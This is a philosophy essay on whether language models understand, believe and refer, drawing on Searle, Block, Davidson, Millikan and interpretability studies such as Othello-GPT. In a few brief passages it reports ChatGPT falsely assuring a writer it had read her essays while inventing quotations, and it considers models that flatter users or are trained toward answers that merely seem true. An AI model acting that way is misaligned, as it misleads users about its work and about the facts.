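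Language models have removed one objection to the Chinese room. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could pass Turing's test in Chinese was so far off as to be science fiction. Opinions differ on what the new programs show. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that people understand quantum mechanics, which they can use to make predictions without deeply grasping why it is as it is. In 1978 Schank said that his program understood, by which he meant that it could represent the chain of causes in a story, but by 2015 he held that no computer understands what people tell it.

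The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports asking ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood language. ChatGPT said that it understood English words, and it explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". A few minutes later it agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and said that it didn't truly understand meaning. The entry treats this inconsistency as a sign that such systems are "not there yet". But neither statement is good evidence, because developers can train a model to claim understanding or to deny it, and ChatGPT could also learn from much of what people have written about computers and understanding. The hamburger explanation is better evidence, though Searle would say that the man in the room could have produced it too, without understanding it.

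### The causal powers of brains

Searle had to say what he has when he reads English that the room lacks. He answered that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, as other organs produce milk or digest food. His example was thirst, some kinds of which occur when a substance called angiotensin II acts on cells in the brain's hypothalamus. He thought anything else that understood would need powers equivalent to the brain's, just as an electric engine must match the output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He allowed that Martians might understand with brains made of something other than neurons, and compared the question of whether they could with whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

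Searle never said which of the brain's causal powers a mind needs. Churchland and Churchland note that he can't have meant all of them, since brains also have the power to smell bad when they rot, and an artificial mind no more needs to copy that than a flying machine needs to lay eggs. They describe an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, built by Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology, which responded to real light and sound much as the natural organs do, but without any of the brain's chemicals. These chips show that at least some of what nervous tissue does is possible in other materials, although they don't see or hear.

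Searle wrote that we credit dogs and monkeys with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us. This rule doesn't settle whether his Martians have mental states, since they behave sensibly but are made of different stuff. If a Martian answered every question about the traveller's train, Searle could not tell us what to examine to find out whether it understood.

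Natural selection could have favoured understanding in Searle's sense even if some other material could produce intelligent behaviour without it. Evolution could only work with the materials available, and in animals with nerve cells, understanding may have been the way to get such behaviour. Some critics therefore go too far when they argue that understanding would be idle because selection could never have favoured it if creatures with and without it behave alike. The lack of a test for understanding also doesn't show that there is nothing to test for, since the man in the room knows that he understands the English stories and not the Chinese ones.

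But he can check only his own case this way. He can't tell from it whether the powers that matter belong to the chemistry of his brain or to the way its states affect one another, which pipes or chips might reproduce. Searle thought it scientifically out of the question that a computer's hardware might happen to produce consciousness, but he admitted that the Chinese room doesn't refute the idea. Nobody can use the room to show that a particular machine lacks the powers of a brain without first saying what those powers are.

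## Functionalism and what has been found inside language models

Functionalists think that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, not because of what the brain is made of. Many words for machine parts also name them by what they do. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, gives the example of a valve-lifter, which is anything that lifts the valves in an engine with a certain organisation.

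The definition looks circular, because it explains mental states partly by other mental states. Functionalists avoid the circle by defining all the states in a psychological theory at once. Block demonstrates the method with a deliberately silly theory: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. We replace "pain" and "worry" with the variables x₁ and x₂, and say that someone, y, is in pain if and only if

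∃x₁ ∃x₂ (pin pricks cause x₁; x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises; x₂ causes brow wrinkling; and y has x₁)

where ∃ means "there is". No mental words are left in the formula. It doesn't mention nerve cells either, so anything whose states have these causes and effects would qualify. A serious theory would have far more states and relations. It might include, for instance, the belief that a meeting is at 12:45, as a state that arises when someone hears the new time and that combines with the belief that her train arrives at 12:30 to produce the belief that she will be on time.

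### Why this is not behaviourism

Like functionalists, behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle defined mental states without referring to the brain. But Ryle thought mental states were dispositions, like the brittleness of a glass that breaks easily, and not inner events that cause what we do. Functionalists think mental states are real causes and effects, and define them partly by their relations to each other. A behaviourist might define wanting an ice cream as a tendency to take one when offered. But as Block notes, someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if she wants even more to lose weight.

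The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but are disposed to behave in every way as if they didn't. A behaviourist has to say that they feel no pain, but a functionalist can say that they do, because their inner states differ from those of people who are not in pain.

Suppose two systems give our traveller the same replies whatever she types. One stores the meeting time and the arrival time and compares them. The other is Block's lookup machine. They differ in functional organisation, so a functionalist can agree that being indistinguishable from a person doesn't show that a system understands. The functionalist can also disagree with Searle and hold that a language model might understand if its inner states are related in the right way.

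A functionalist has to deny that the lookup machine also has a single state for the 12:45 meeting. Someone might count being at any of the countless points in its tree where the traveller has given that time as such a state. The functionalist has a good reason to disagree, because changing the stored reply at one point would not change the replies at the others, whereas changing a record of the meeting time would change every reply that depends on it.

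### How much has to match

According to Block, the theory that defines mental states can come from common sense or from scientific psychology. The common-sense theory is that people mostly believe what they see, draw obvious conclusions and act on them. A scientific theory might add how many things people can keep in mind at once and which mistakes they tend to make. A language model could fit the common-sense theory but not the scientific one.

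Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe, for example, how the model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92, while others work out that it ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce 95. By common-sense standards, the model is adding two numbers. Its procedure differs from the one children learn at school, although working out the final digits resembles carrying. Under a theory that specified each step of the school method, the model would therefore be doing something else.

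A functional theory with too much detail would exclude Block's Martians, who are intelligent but have a different psychology from ours. The common-sense theory seems the better guide to whether a model understands at all, since we credit people with understanding without knowing how their memory works. But it doesn't settle how many of the roles a system must fill. A chatbot may have states that combine as premises do and yet lack most of the links that connect a person's beliefs to seeing and moving.

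### Meaning as a place in a network of inferences

Conceptual role semantics is functionalism about meaning. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) explains a symbol's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other symbols to connect what we perceive with what we do. Suppose someone has an inner sentence linking "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is an animal". The link means "if … then" when, for example, accepting that Felix is a cat tends to make her accept that he is an animal, and accepting that he isn't an animal tends to make her deny that he is a cat.

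This theory suits language models, because a system that has never seen a cat could still have a symbol with the right place in the network. Piantadosi and Hill defended a view of this kind in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite an experiment that supports it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, which had learned only from text, grids of 0s containing a single 1, each labelled with a word for where the 1 was. After seeing examples of only some directions, such as north and east, the model could also name south and west. It could do this even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. Remembering which word goes with which grid would not have been enough, so the model must have learned how the directions relate to one another.

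A defender of the theory has to decide which inferences count. One person may infer that a tiger is dangerous, and another may not. If every inference counts, they mean different things by "tiger", and each of them changes the word's meaning by learning something new about tigers. Philosophers call this problem holism. If only inferences that are true by definition count, "cat" and "dog" mean the same thing, since both imply "animal" and little else. Block proposed asking how similar two meanings are instead of whether they are the same. A model's word "tiger" could then mean nearly what ours does, even if the model didn't make some of the inferences we make.

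Another difficulty is that sentences are true or false because of how things are, not because of other sentences. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if asking whether Napoleon won at Waterloo just meant carrying out some procedure on symbols, the question wouldn't be about Napoleon. Fred Dretske made the same point with the analogy that you can't make ice cream without cream, however fast you turn the crank. Block answers that meaning has two factors, a conceptual role inside the head and a relation to the world that determines what the words refer to. This answers Fodor well, but it also means that a model with perfect conceptual roles would have only one of the two factors.

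It is also unclear whether what a model learns from text amounts to inference. In 1977 the philosopher Hartry Field defined conceptual roles by conditional probability. Sentences A and B have the same role for a person if, for every sentence C,

P(A | C) = P(B | C)

The conditional probabilities in Field's definition are credences, which measure how likely someone thinks a sentence is to be true. Language models also compute conditional probabilities, but of which text comes next. Someone who learns that Felix is a cat becomes almost certain that he is an animal, whereas a model that has just processed "Felix is a cat" will give "Felix is an animal" a low probability as the next sentence, because people rarely write it.

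Still, people's writing is full of inferences, and predicting it well may require inner states related to each other as premises are to conclusions. A model couldn't store Field's probabilities one by one, since by Gilbert Harman's calculation thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion of them. Block also insisted that conceptual roles are causal, so to find out whether a model has them, we have to know what causes what inside the network, not just the statistics of its text.

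### Carrying information and being used

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof but was picking up unintended cues from the people around him. Because we can't assume that language models work as we do inside, Grzankowski recommends studying their inner workings directly, which is the aim of the field of interpretability.

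Researchers in this field require that a suspected inner representation carry information about the thing it represents and that the system use that information. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. Under Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable.

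To test for information, researchers train a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to work out some fact from the network's activity. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It treats the activity at one stage of processing as a list of numbers x and computes

w · x + b

where training has chosen the weights w and the number b. A positive result means that the probe judges the fact to hold. If the probe is right about new cases, the activity carries the information.

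The network may not use that information, however. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows only a correlation. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity and see whether the output changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that has processed "I ate these" and so makes "apples" more probable than "apple". Part of the model's activity seems to mark "these" as plural. If editing that part makes "apple" more probable, the model was using it to keep track of number. Millière and Buckner report a real experiment of this kind, in which erasing information about number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

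### Othello without a board

The best-known use of both tests began with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. This can happen to the same disc several times, so you can't tell what colour a square is now just from who played there.

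Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves almost every time. The researchers had chosen one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model still produced legal moves almost every time in those games, so it wasn't repeating games it had stored.

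Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the best of them were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this wasn't enough to show that the model represented the board. Its activity might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes, which had been trained on many boards, might have computed the position from that list. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activity so that it represented a black disc as white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using the representation of the board and not just the list of moves.

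Linear probes had done badly in this study, which left room for a doubt that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. A clever program could detect jet streams in a climate model even if no variable in the model stands for one, and the board might be present in Othello-GPT only in that sense. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues answered much of this doubt by training linear probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white. These probes identified the contents of the squares almost perfectly, and because linear probes can compute little themselves, their success suggests that the model itself represents the board.

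In 2024, however, Lin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules. One rule updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares near the end. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its board representation in the last few moves.

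The editing experiments are still evidence that the network has a model of the board, though some people take the local rules to show that it doesn't. The rules may be how the network gets from the moves to the board and from the board to the next move. But they weaken the case for expecting legal moves in positions unlike any in training, since a collection of local rules may have gaps where a general method would not. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which permits some sequences and forbids others. Keeping track of a board is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a model could represent how trains or catapults work.

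### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these show that language models have three kinds of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It has understanding of the state of the world if the connections it makes match the facts and it keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does. It has principled understanding if it replaces separate facts with the rule behind them.

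Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or received a picture of it. Other bridges produced at most a weaker response. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what Claude writes, but it is less clear evidence of how Claude normally uses the pattern, because activity that strong never occurs in ordinary use. Flipping one disc in Othello-GPT was a better test of normal use. The method used to find such patterns, a sparse autoencoder, is also open to dispute. One group reported in 2025 that it picks out apparently meaningful patterns even in networks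 with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Beckmann and Queloz illustrate principles with clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers up to 112 in this way, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

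The researchers worked out how. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, so that adding two numbers becomes turning through one angle and then the other. It combines the angles using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and in effect scores each possible answer c by adding up

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different values of k. Each term is greatest when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well, but they are different ones for different values of k, so the right answer comes out clearly ahead in the total. The researchers confirmed this account by switching off parts of the network. The network had memorised its sums first, and its success on new ones came as training removed the memorised answers and left the general method.

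Beckmann and Queloz say that this network meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding. That seems too generous, since few people would say that a pocket calculator with the same circuit understood why its answers were right. The network found the method for itself, but a functionalist who defines understanding by present organisation can't appeal to that history. The network shows that training on examples can produce a general method instead of a list of answers, which many sceptics had doubted.

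Large models use general methods, shortcuts and memorised text all at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". They describe a 2025 study in which Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The models became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but kept most of their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage in front of them. Knowing a model's general methods is therefore not enough to tell us which mechanism produced a given answer. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better than models at noticing and overriding them.

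### From representations to beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions that leading theories place on mental representation. They ask whether a model's internal states carry information about what they represent, whether the model uses that information, whether the states combine as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning, whether their structure mirrors what they represent, and whether some process selected them for representing it. They conclude that the models meet all five.

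Some of the evidence comes from full-sized chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When it wrote rhyming poetry, patterns for possible rhyme words became active before it wrote the line leading up to them. The researchers also found that the same patterns represented a given concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate parts of the network put the result into the right language. A newer method, the activation oracle, uses one language model to answer questions in plain English about another's activity. Goldstein and Levinstein think it partly answers the worry that a probe may work out an answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activity. But because an oracle is itself a language model, it can compute far more than a simple probe, so researchers also need to check its answers by intervening on the model being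 studied.

Beliefs also have to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still open whether language models meet this requirement. They don't accept that producing text is too limited to count as acting, since a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires. They are impressed by coding agents, which are language models that write a plan, edit files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. But these agents take their goals from a user's instructions and, in the form Goldstein and Levinstein describe, start each session with no memory of the last. The point about goals is a weak objection, since employees also take many of their goals from someone else.

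Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. A small change in how a user words a request can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply is risky because it could explain almost any inconsistency as an attempt to please. It becomes a serious hypothesis only if somebody finds inner states that stay the same while the answers change.

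### What a filled role would leave open

Suppose researchers find a state in a chatbot that records the time of the traveller's meeting. They change the recorded time from 12:45 to 12:20 without changing her message, and the chatbot tells her she will be ten minutes late. When they ask whether she has time for a coffee first, its answer changes too. This would be good evidence that the state fills much of the role of a belief about the meeting.

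Searle could accept all of it, because the man in the room could have numbers on his scratch paper that fill the same role without his knowing that anyone had a meeting. The experiment can show that something fills the role of a belief, but the claim that whatever fills that role is a belief is an assumption taken from functionalism.

Block thought functionalism's main weakness was that something could apparently have all the causes and effects of pain without being pain. In 1986 he was nevertheless inclined to accept a functionalist account of belief and meaning, though not of experience. He recognised that this might commit him to the possibility of beings that share our beliefs but never feel anything. If he was right, a chatbot's lack of feelings would be no reason to deny that it believes the meeting is at 12:45.

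He would still have asked what makes the state about a meeting. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that different sets of things in the world can be related to one another in the same way, so the relations among a model's states may fit more than one set. Something besides those relations has to determine which set the states are about.

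## Causal history and what words and thoughts are about

Many philosophers think that what a system's words and inner states are about depends partly on its past. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines a woman who grew up among "cogs", animals that look and behave exactly like dogs but are a different kind of creature. She learned to call them "dogs", and when she first meets a real dog, she says "That's a dog." Davidson thinks she is mistaken, because her word "dog" applies only to cogs. A woman who grew up with dogs would say the same thing and be right. The two women might behave alike and even have identical brains, but they would still mean different things by "dog".

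Davidson took the argument from Putnam, whose example was a planet where the rivers contain a different substance that people there call "water". If they are right, neither a transcript nor a complete map of a chatbot's network could show on its own that its word "train" is about trains. And if nothing in the chatbot is about trains or meetings, it has no premises from which to reason that the traveller will be on time.

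### Talk that would go on without the world

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and by chance traces a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn him. Putnam then imagined a machine that plays Turing's imitation game well but has no sense organs or limbs. It can chat about apples but couldn't recognise one or pick one up. Two such machines could play the game with each other, and would keep talking the same way even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that their talk doesn't refer to apples, just as the ant's line doesn't depict Churchill.

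People's talk about apples connects with apples in two ways. Seeing an apple can lead us to say that there is one, and deciding to buy some can send us to a shop. Putnam's machines have neither connection. He accepted that they have a weak link to apples through their programmers, who have seen some, but he thought this wasn't enough for their words to refer to apples, because the machines would say the same things even if apples no longer existed.

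But we also talk about things that no longer exist. Balzac died in 1850, and we can still talk about him because a chain of speech and writing connects us to him. A language model isn't much like the ant, because Churchill helped shape what was written about him in the model's training text, whereas he had nothing to do with the shape of the ant's line. Many current chatbots can also look up a timetable on the web and book a seat, so they have some of the connections that Putnam's machines lacked.

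In an objection to Turing's test published in 1990, Davidson left out the human competitor and asked whether an interrogator could tell from typed answers that a single object was thinking. He argued that if the answers are grammatical and show knowledge of the world, this can't be an accident, and thought must be responsible for them. But the thought may be that of a programmer who understands English and connected the words so that they produce sensible answers, and the object itself might mean nothing by them. The interrogator can't learn from the transcript how the object's words are connected with things.

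Davidson therefore wanted the interrogator to see the object and watch it respond to things they could both perceive. Even this might not be enough. A computer with a camera might print "That's a dog" whenever a dog came near, only because an engineer had programmed it to, and Davidson denied that such a computer would know anything about dogs. We can assume that a person learned the word from dealing with dogs or from people who had, but we have to find out how a machine came to use it. Davidson did not rule out thinking machines, and said he would still count a friend as a person if the friend turned out to be made of silicon.

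He admitted that it is unclear exactly which kinds of history thought requires. One of his examples is that you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with. If knowing someone by letter counts, written words can supply at least some of the connection he wanted. The change to the traveller's meeting leads her to tell the chatbot about it, so the meeting affects what the chatbot writes, much as it would affect the reply of a friend she had written to, although the friend, unlike the chatbot, has also been to meetings.

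### Swampman

Davidson's best-known example is a creature with no past at all. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes the 1987 passage in which he imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body is reduced to its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise his friends, since he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts.

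Davidson thought it made no difference how a thinking creature came into existence, as long as it had since learned from dealing with the world. He allowed that Swampman could acquire thoughts in time, despite its strange birth.

Many philosophers find it obvious that Swampman would think from the moment he exists. If somebody told him that a meeting had moved to 12:45, he would turn up at 12:45. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want to explain the mind scientifically. Swampman was the main reason they gave for rejecting theories in which content depends on a history of evolution and learning. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls people who react this way "Swampman intuitionists".

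Millikan had given her own example of an accidental double in 1984, and she defends the view that it would have no thoughts. She first considers whether the dispute is merely verbal. William James told of campers who argued about whether one of them had gone around a squirrel. The camper had walked around its tree, but the squirrel had moved around the trunk to keep its belly towards him, so he had gone around it in one sense but not in another. Similarly, human thoughts normally come with an evolutionary past, a history of learning, a certain brain structure and certain ways of responding to the surroundings. Swampman lacks the first two, so perhaps we may choose whether to call what he does "thinking".

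Millikan argues that the issue is more than a choice of words. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from common ancestors and natural selection keeps them alike. We can learn about human minds from a sample of people for the same reason. We can also predict what Swampman will do from what we know about Davidson, because they have the same physical structure. But Swampman resembles the rest of us only because he happens to match one of us. In her view, human psychology therefore doesn't include him, even though many of its predictions would be true of him.

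She also argues that nothing could make his thoughts correct or incorrect. No part of his head evolved for forming beliefs or removing contradictions, so nothing determines whether he is using his brain properly. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, "that is as much its function as thinking". She concludes that he doesn't think, because he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

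The historical view is more convincing for thoughts about particular people and kinds of thing than for arithmetic. Swampman can't remember a friend he has never met, and if that friend has an identical twin, it is hard to see what would make a name he utters refer to one twin rather than the other. But suppose he adds 2 hours 50 minutes to 9:40 and gets 12:20. He seems to have made a mistake, and we can see this without knowing anything about his ancestors. Millikan has to say that the answer is wrong only by the standards of someone who wants the sum done.

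### How a state can be wrong

Despite the trouble with Swampman, theories like Millikan's can explain how a representation can be wrong, an advantage Godfrey-Smith (1998) emphasises in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*. Suppose flies normally cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but a bee occasionally causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is correct both times. As Millière and Buckner explain, a theory based only on causes therefore makes error impossible.

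These theories solve the problem by appealing to what the state is for. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is how hearts helped our ancestors survive, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform that function. Likewise, if natural selection preserved the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state's function is to detect flies, and it is wrong when a bee causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes such theories as deriving the standards of correctness for content from functions. On these theories, functions are a matter of fact, so the frog's state can have the function of detecting flies without anyone wanting it to.

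Learning can also give inner states functions. Dretske emphasised cases in which an inner state comes to control an animal's behaviour because it indicates something useful. A bird that has learned to avoid a foul-tasting kind of butterfly may have a state whose function is to indicate that kind, even if the bird's ancestors never met one.

It is often hard to say exactly which function a state has. A frog that snaps at small dark moving things will catch flies, so selection might have favoured a detector of small dark moving things just as well as a detector of flies. If the state's function is to detect small dark moving things, it is correct even when it responds to a bee. A theory of function allows for error, but it may not settle what counts as one.

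Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for misrepresentation inside a language model. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe finds that the state that normally records the subject's number has registered it as plural. If changing that state to singular corrects the verb, this is evidence that the model misrepresented the number. But without a theory that gives the state the function of recording number, the experiment shows only that one state caused another.

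### The octopus and the island

A model could learn from text alone whether a noun is singular, which is a fact about language. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone can't teach a model anything beyond such facts. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but by finding patterns in the signals it eventually learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

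The octopus does well with small talk. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be useless here, because it had never learned what words like "bear" and "stick" refer to.

The story illustrates the grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. If you knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, each definition would lead you to more words you didn't understand. A model trained on text alone appears to be in the same position, though with far more text. According to Millière and Buckner, Bender and Koller conclude from this that language models can't learn meaning at all.

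Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour hasn't held for language models. Current chatbots can suggest what to do with sticks when a bear attacks, and can explain how to build a catapult. They were trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including accounts of encounters with bears and instructions for making weapons. Bender and Koller could reply that giving good advice about bears isn't the same as knowing what a bear is. But they would then need a reason other than failure in an emergency to say that the advice isn't about bears.

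### Words that arrive with a history

The octopus learned its words from people who had encountered coconuts. Putnam and another philosopher, Saul Kripke, argued that this kind of history can be enough for reference. For example, someone names a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches people who never met him. They may know almost nothing about him, or have mostly false beliefs about him, and still refer to him when they use the name.

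Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this argument to language models in 2024. Models learn names from text whose writers were already using those names to refer to people and things. ChatGPT once told Frankish that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and another time that he married in Paris. Both statements could therefore be about Balzac, and at least one was false. Millière and Buckner explain that the argument assumes language models can count as part of a linguistic community with the right connections to the world.

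Kripke added a condition that language models may not meet. The person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she lacks that intention, and she is now talking about the aardvark. If language models have no intentions, they can't meet this condition.

Steffen Koch replied in 2025 that a model's design can replace the speaker's intention, because engineers build models to reproduce the ways people use words, and this preserves the connection between past and present uses. Jessica Pepp went further that year, arguing that borrowing a word needs no intention because mechanical repetition can pass on its reference. Her evidence included cases in which people refer to things involuntarily. Koch's reply explains why a model's words keep their reference, but it gives the reliability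 of the design a role that Kripke gave to the speaker. That is enough if Kripke required intentions only to stop words changing their reference, but not if he wanted them for their own sake.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that three plausible claims can't all be true: that what chatbots write is meaningful, that words are meaningful only if whoever produces them intends to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Bender rejects the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as chatbots.

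They think we need the first claim to say what is wrong with chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays and sent it links. It assured her that it was reading every word, but quoted lines she had never written. If the assurance had no meaning, it couldn't have been false.

Stone and Stojnić argue against the second claim using slips of the tongue. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. She has then said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz, even though she never intended to say anything about rats. They conclude that the words we produce depend on which items we retrieve from our mental vocabulary, whatever we intended. Each item gets its identity from a chain of uses that leads back to the word's invention. "Racket" for tennis equipment and "racket" for a noise are therefore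 two words with separate histories. A language model also learns to separate them, because each tends to appear near different words.

People who make slips usually mean what they say, so one could object that slips don't show that something without any intentions could use words. Stone and Stojnić's comparison with a chess program helps to answer this. The program doesn't intend to follow the rules, but its outputs are still chess moves because they conform to the rules of a game that people play. Similarly, the meaning of an English sentence may depend on a community of people with intentions, even if the system that produced the sentence has none.

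Words like "she" and "that" are harder to explain, because what they refer to changes with the occasion. Many philosophers say that the speaker's intention determines their reference, but Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules do. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although the sentence would make sense if it referred to Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić argue that people would choose Thatcher if they simply looked for the most sensible intention. Some readers may not hear the sentence this way, and a theory of every context-dependent word needs more support than this example.

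### Names that nobody had used before

A chain of past uses can't explain what a new name refers to. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this problem in 2024, although they otherwise think that language models resemble libraries or printing presses, which pass on meaning from people's writing. They asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe the person under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which oversaw the Terror, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They concluded that the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Nobody had used it for him before, so GPT-4 couldn't have borrowed the reference.

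Lederman and Mahowald's solution is to credit the model with an intention to refer to Robespierre if this best explains its behaviour. Their view of language models as libraries then has to accommodate interpretationism. Pepp suggests a basic ability to have an object in mind, which is less demanding because it doesn't require beliefs or intentions.

Stone and Stojnić deny that an intention is needed to determine whom the name refers to. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes the same description, but has confused Robespierre with another politician, Paul Barras. They say the text is still about Robespierre. This is less obvious than they suggest, because Kripke's examples show that we can say false things about one person that happen to be true of another, so the friend may have described Barras badly. If the point of the game is for others to identify the figure from the description,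 Robespierre is the right answer, but that follows from the purpose of the game and does not establish what invented names refer to in general.

A language model might invent a name simply because the description it has produced needs one. We could test whether it had a particular person in mind by checking whether a state that represents Robespierre guided the description, and whether changing that state would have produced a description of someone else. This experiment could show that the model's processing singled out one person, but we would also need a theory of what makes inner states about things to conclude that the state was about Robespierre.

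### From predicting text to representing the world

Inherited reference explains how the model's words can be about the world more easily than it explains how its inner states can, because nobody used those states to refer to anything before the model had them. On a theory like Millikan's or Dretske's, what the states are about depends on what training selected them to do.

Pretraining selects states that help to predict text. Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that this selection could give the states functions concerning the outside world. Training may preserve a state that tracks meeting times in stories because it improves predictions about the stories. If the text gives a meeting time as 12:45 when it is really 12:15, the state fulfills its function by recording 12:45.

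Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied in 2025 that post-training can supply the missing function. Like Hofweber and colleagues, they appeal to raters' preference for accurate answers, but they use it to explain how inner states can represent the world rather than how they can count as beliefs. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so if training favours a state because it helps produce accurate answers, that state can have a function concerning the world. According to Millière and Buckner, this argument implies that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A robot could have both even if its training selected no states for that function.

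An existing state can gain a new function. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them could fly, but now feathers are also for flight. Post-training therefore doesn't have to create new states for tracking facts. It can give new functions to states from pretraining by preserving them because they help the model answer truthfully.

What post-training selects for is as uncertain as what evolution selected the frog's state to detect. Training may reward answers that seem true rather than answers that are true, which was also a problem for the argument about belief. Automatic checks don't remove this uncertainty, even in arithmetic. A program that marks "12:30" correct checks only that two numbers match, and the training would have been the same if the problems had been about buses instead of trains. Rewarding a chatbot for booking journeys that got people to their meetings would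 connect it more strongly to actual trains.

Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained chatbot, creating a chatbot version of Swampman. It would give the traveller the same answers as the trained chatbot, but on Mollo and Millière's account its states would represent nothing about the world, because no training had selected them. On Stone and Stojnić's account, its outputs wouldn't even be English words, because no chain of uses would connect them with anyone who spoke English. Someone who thinks Swampman has thoughts will find these conclusions hard to accept. But actual chatbots have a history, which includes training on text that people wrote about real trains, so the comparison with Swampman isn't enough to show that their words or states aren't about anything.

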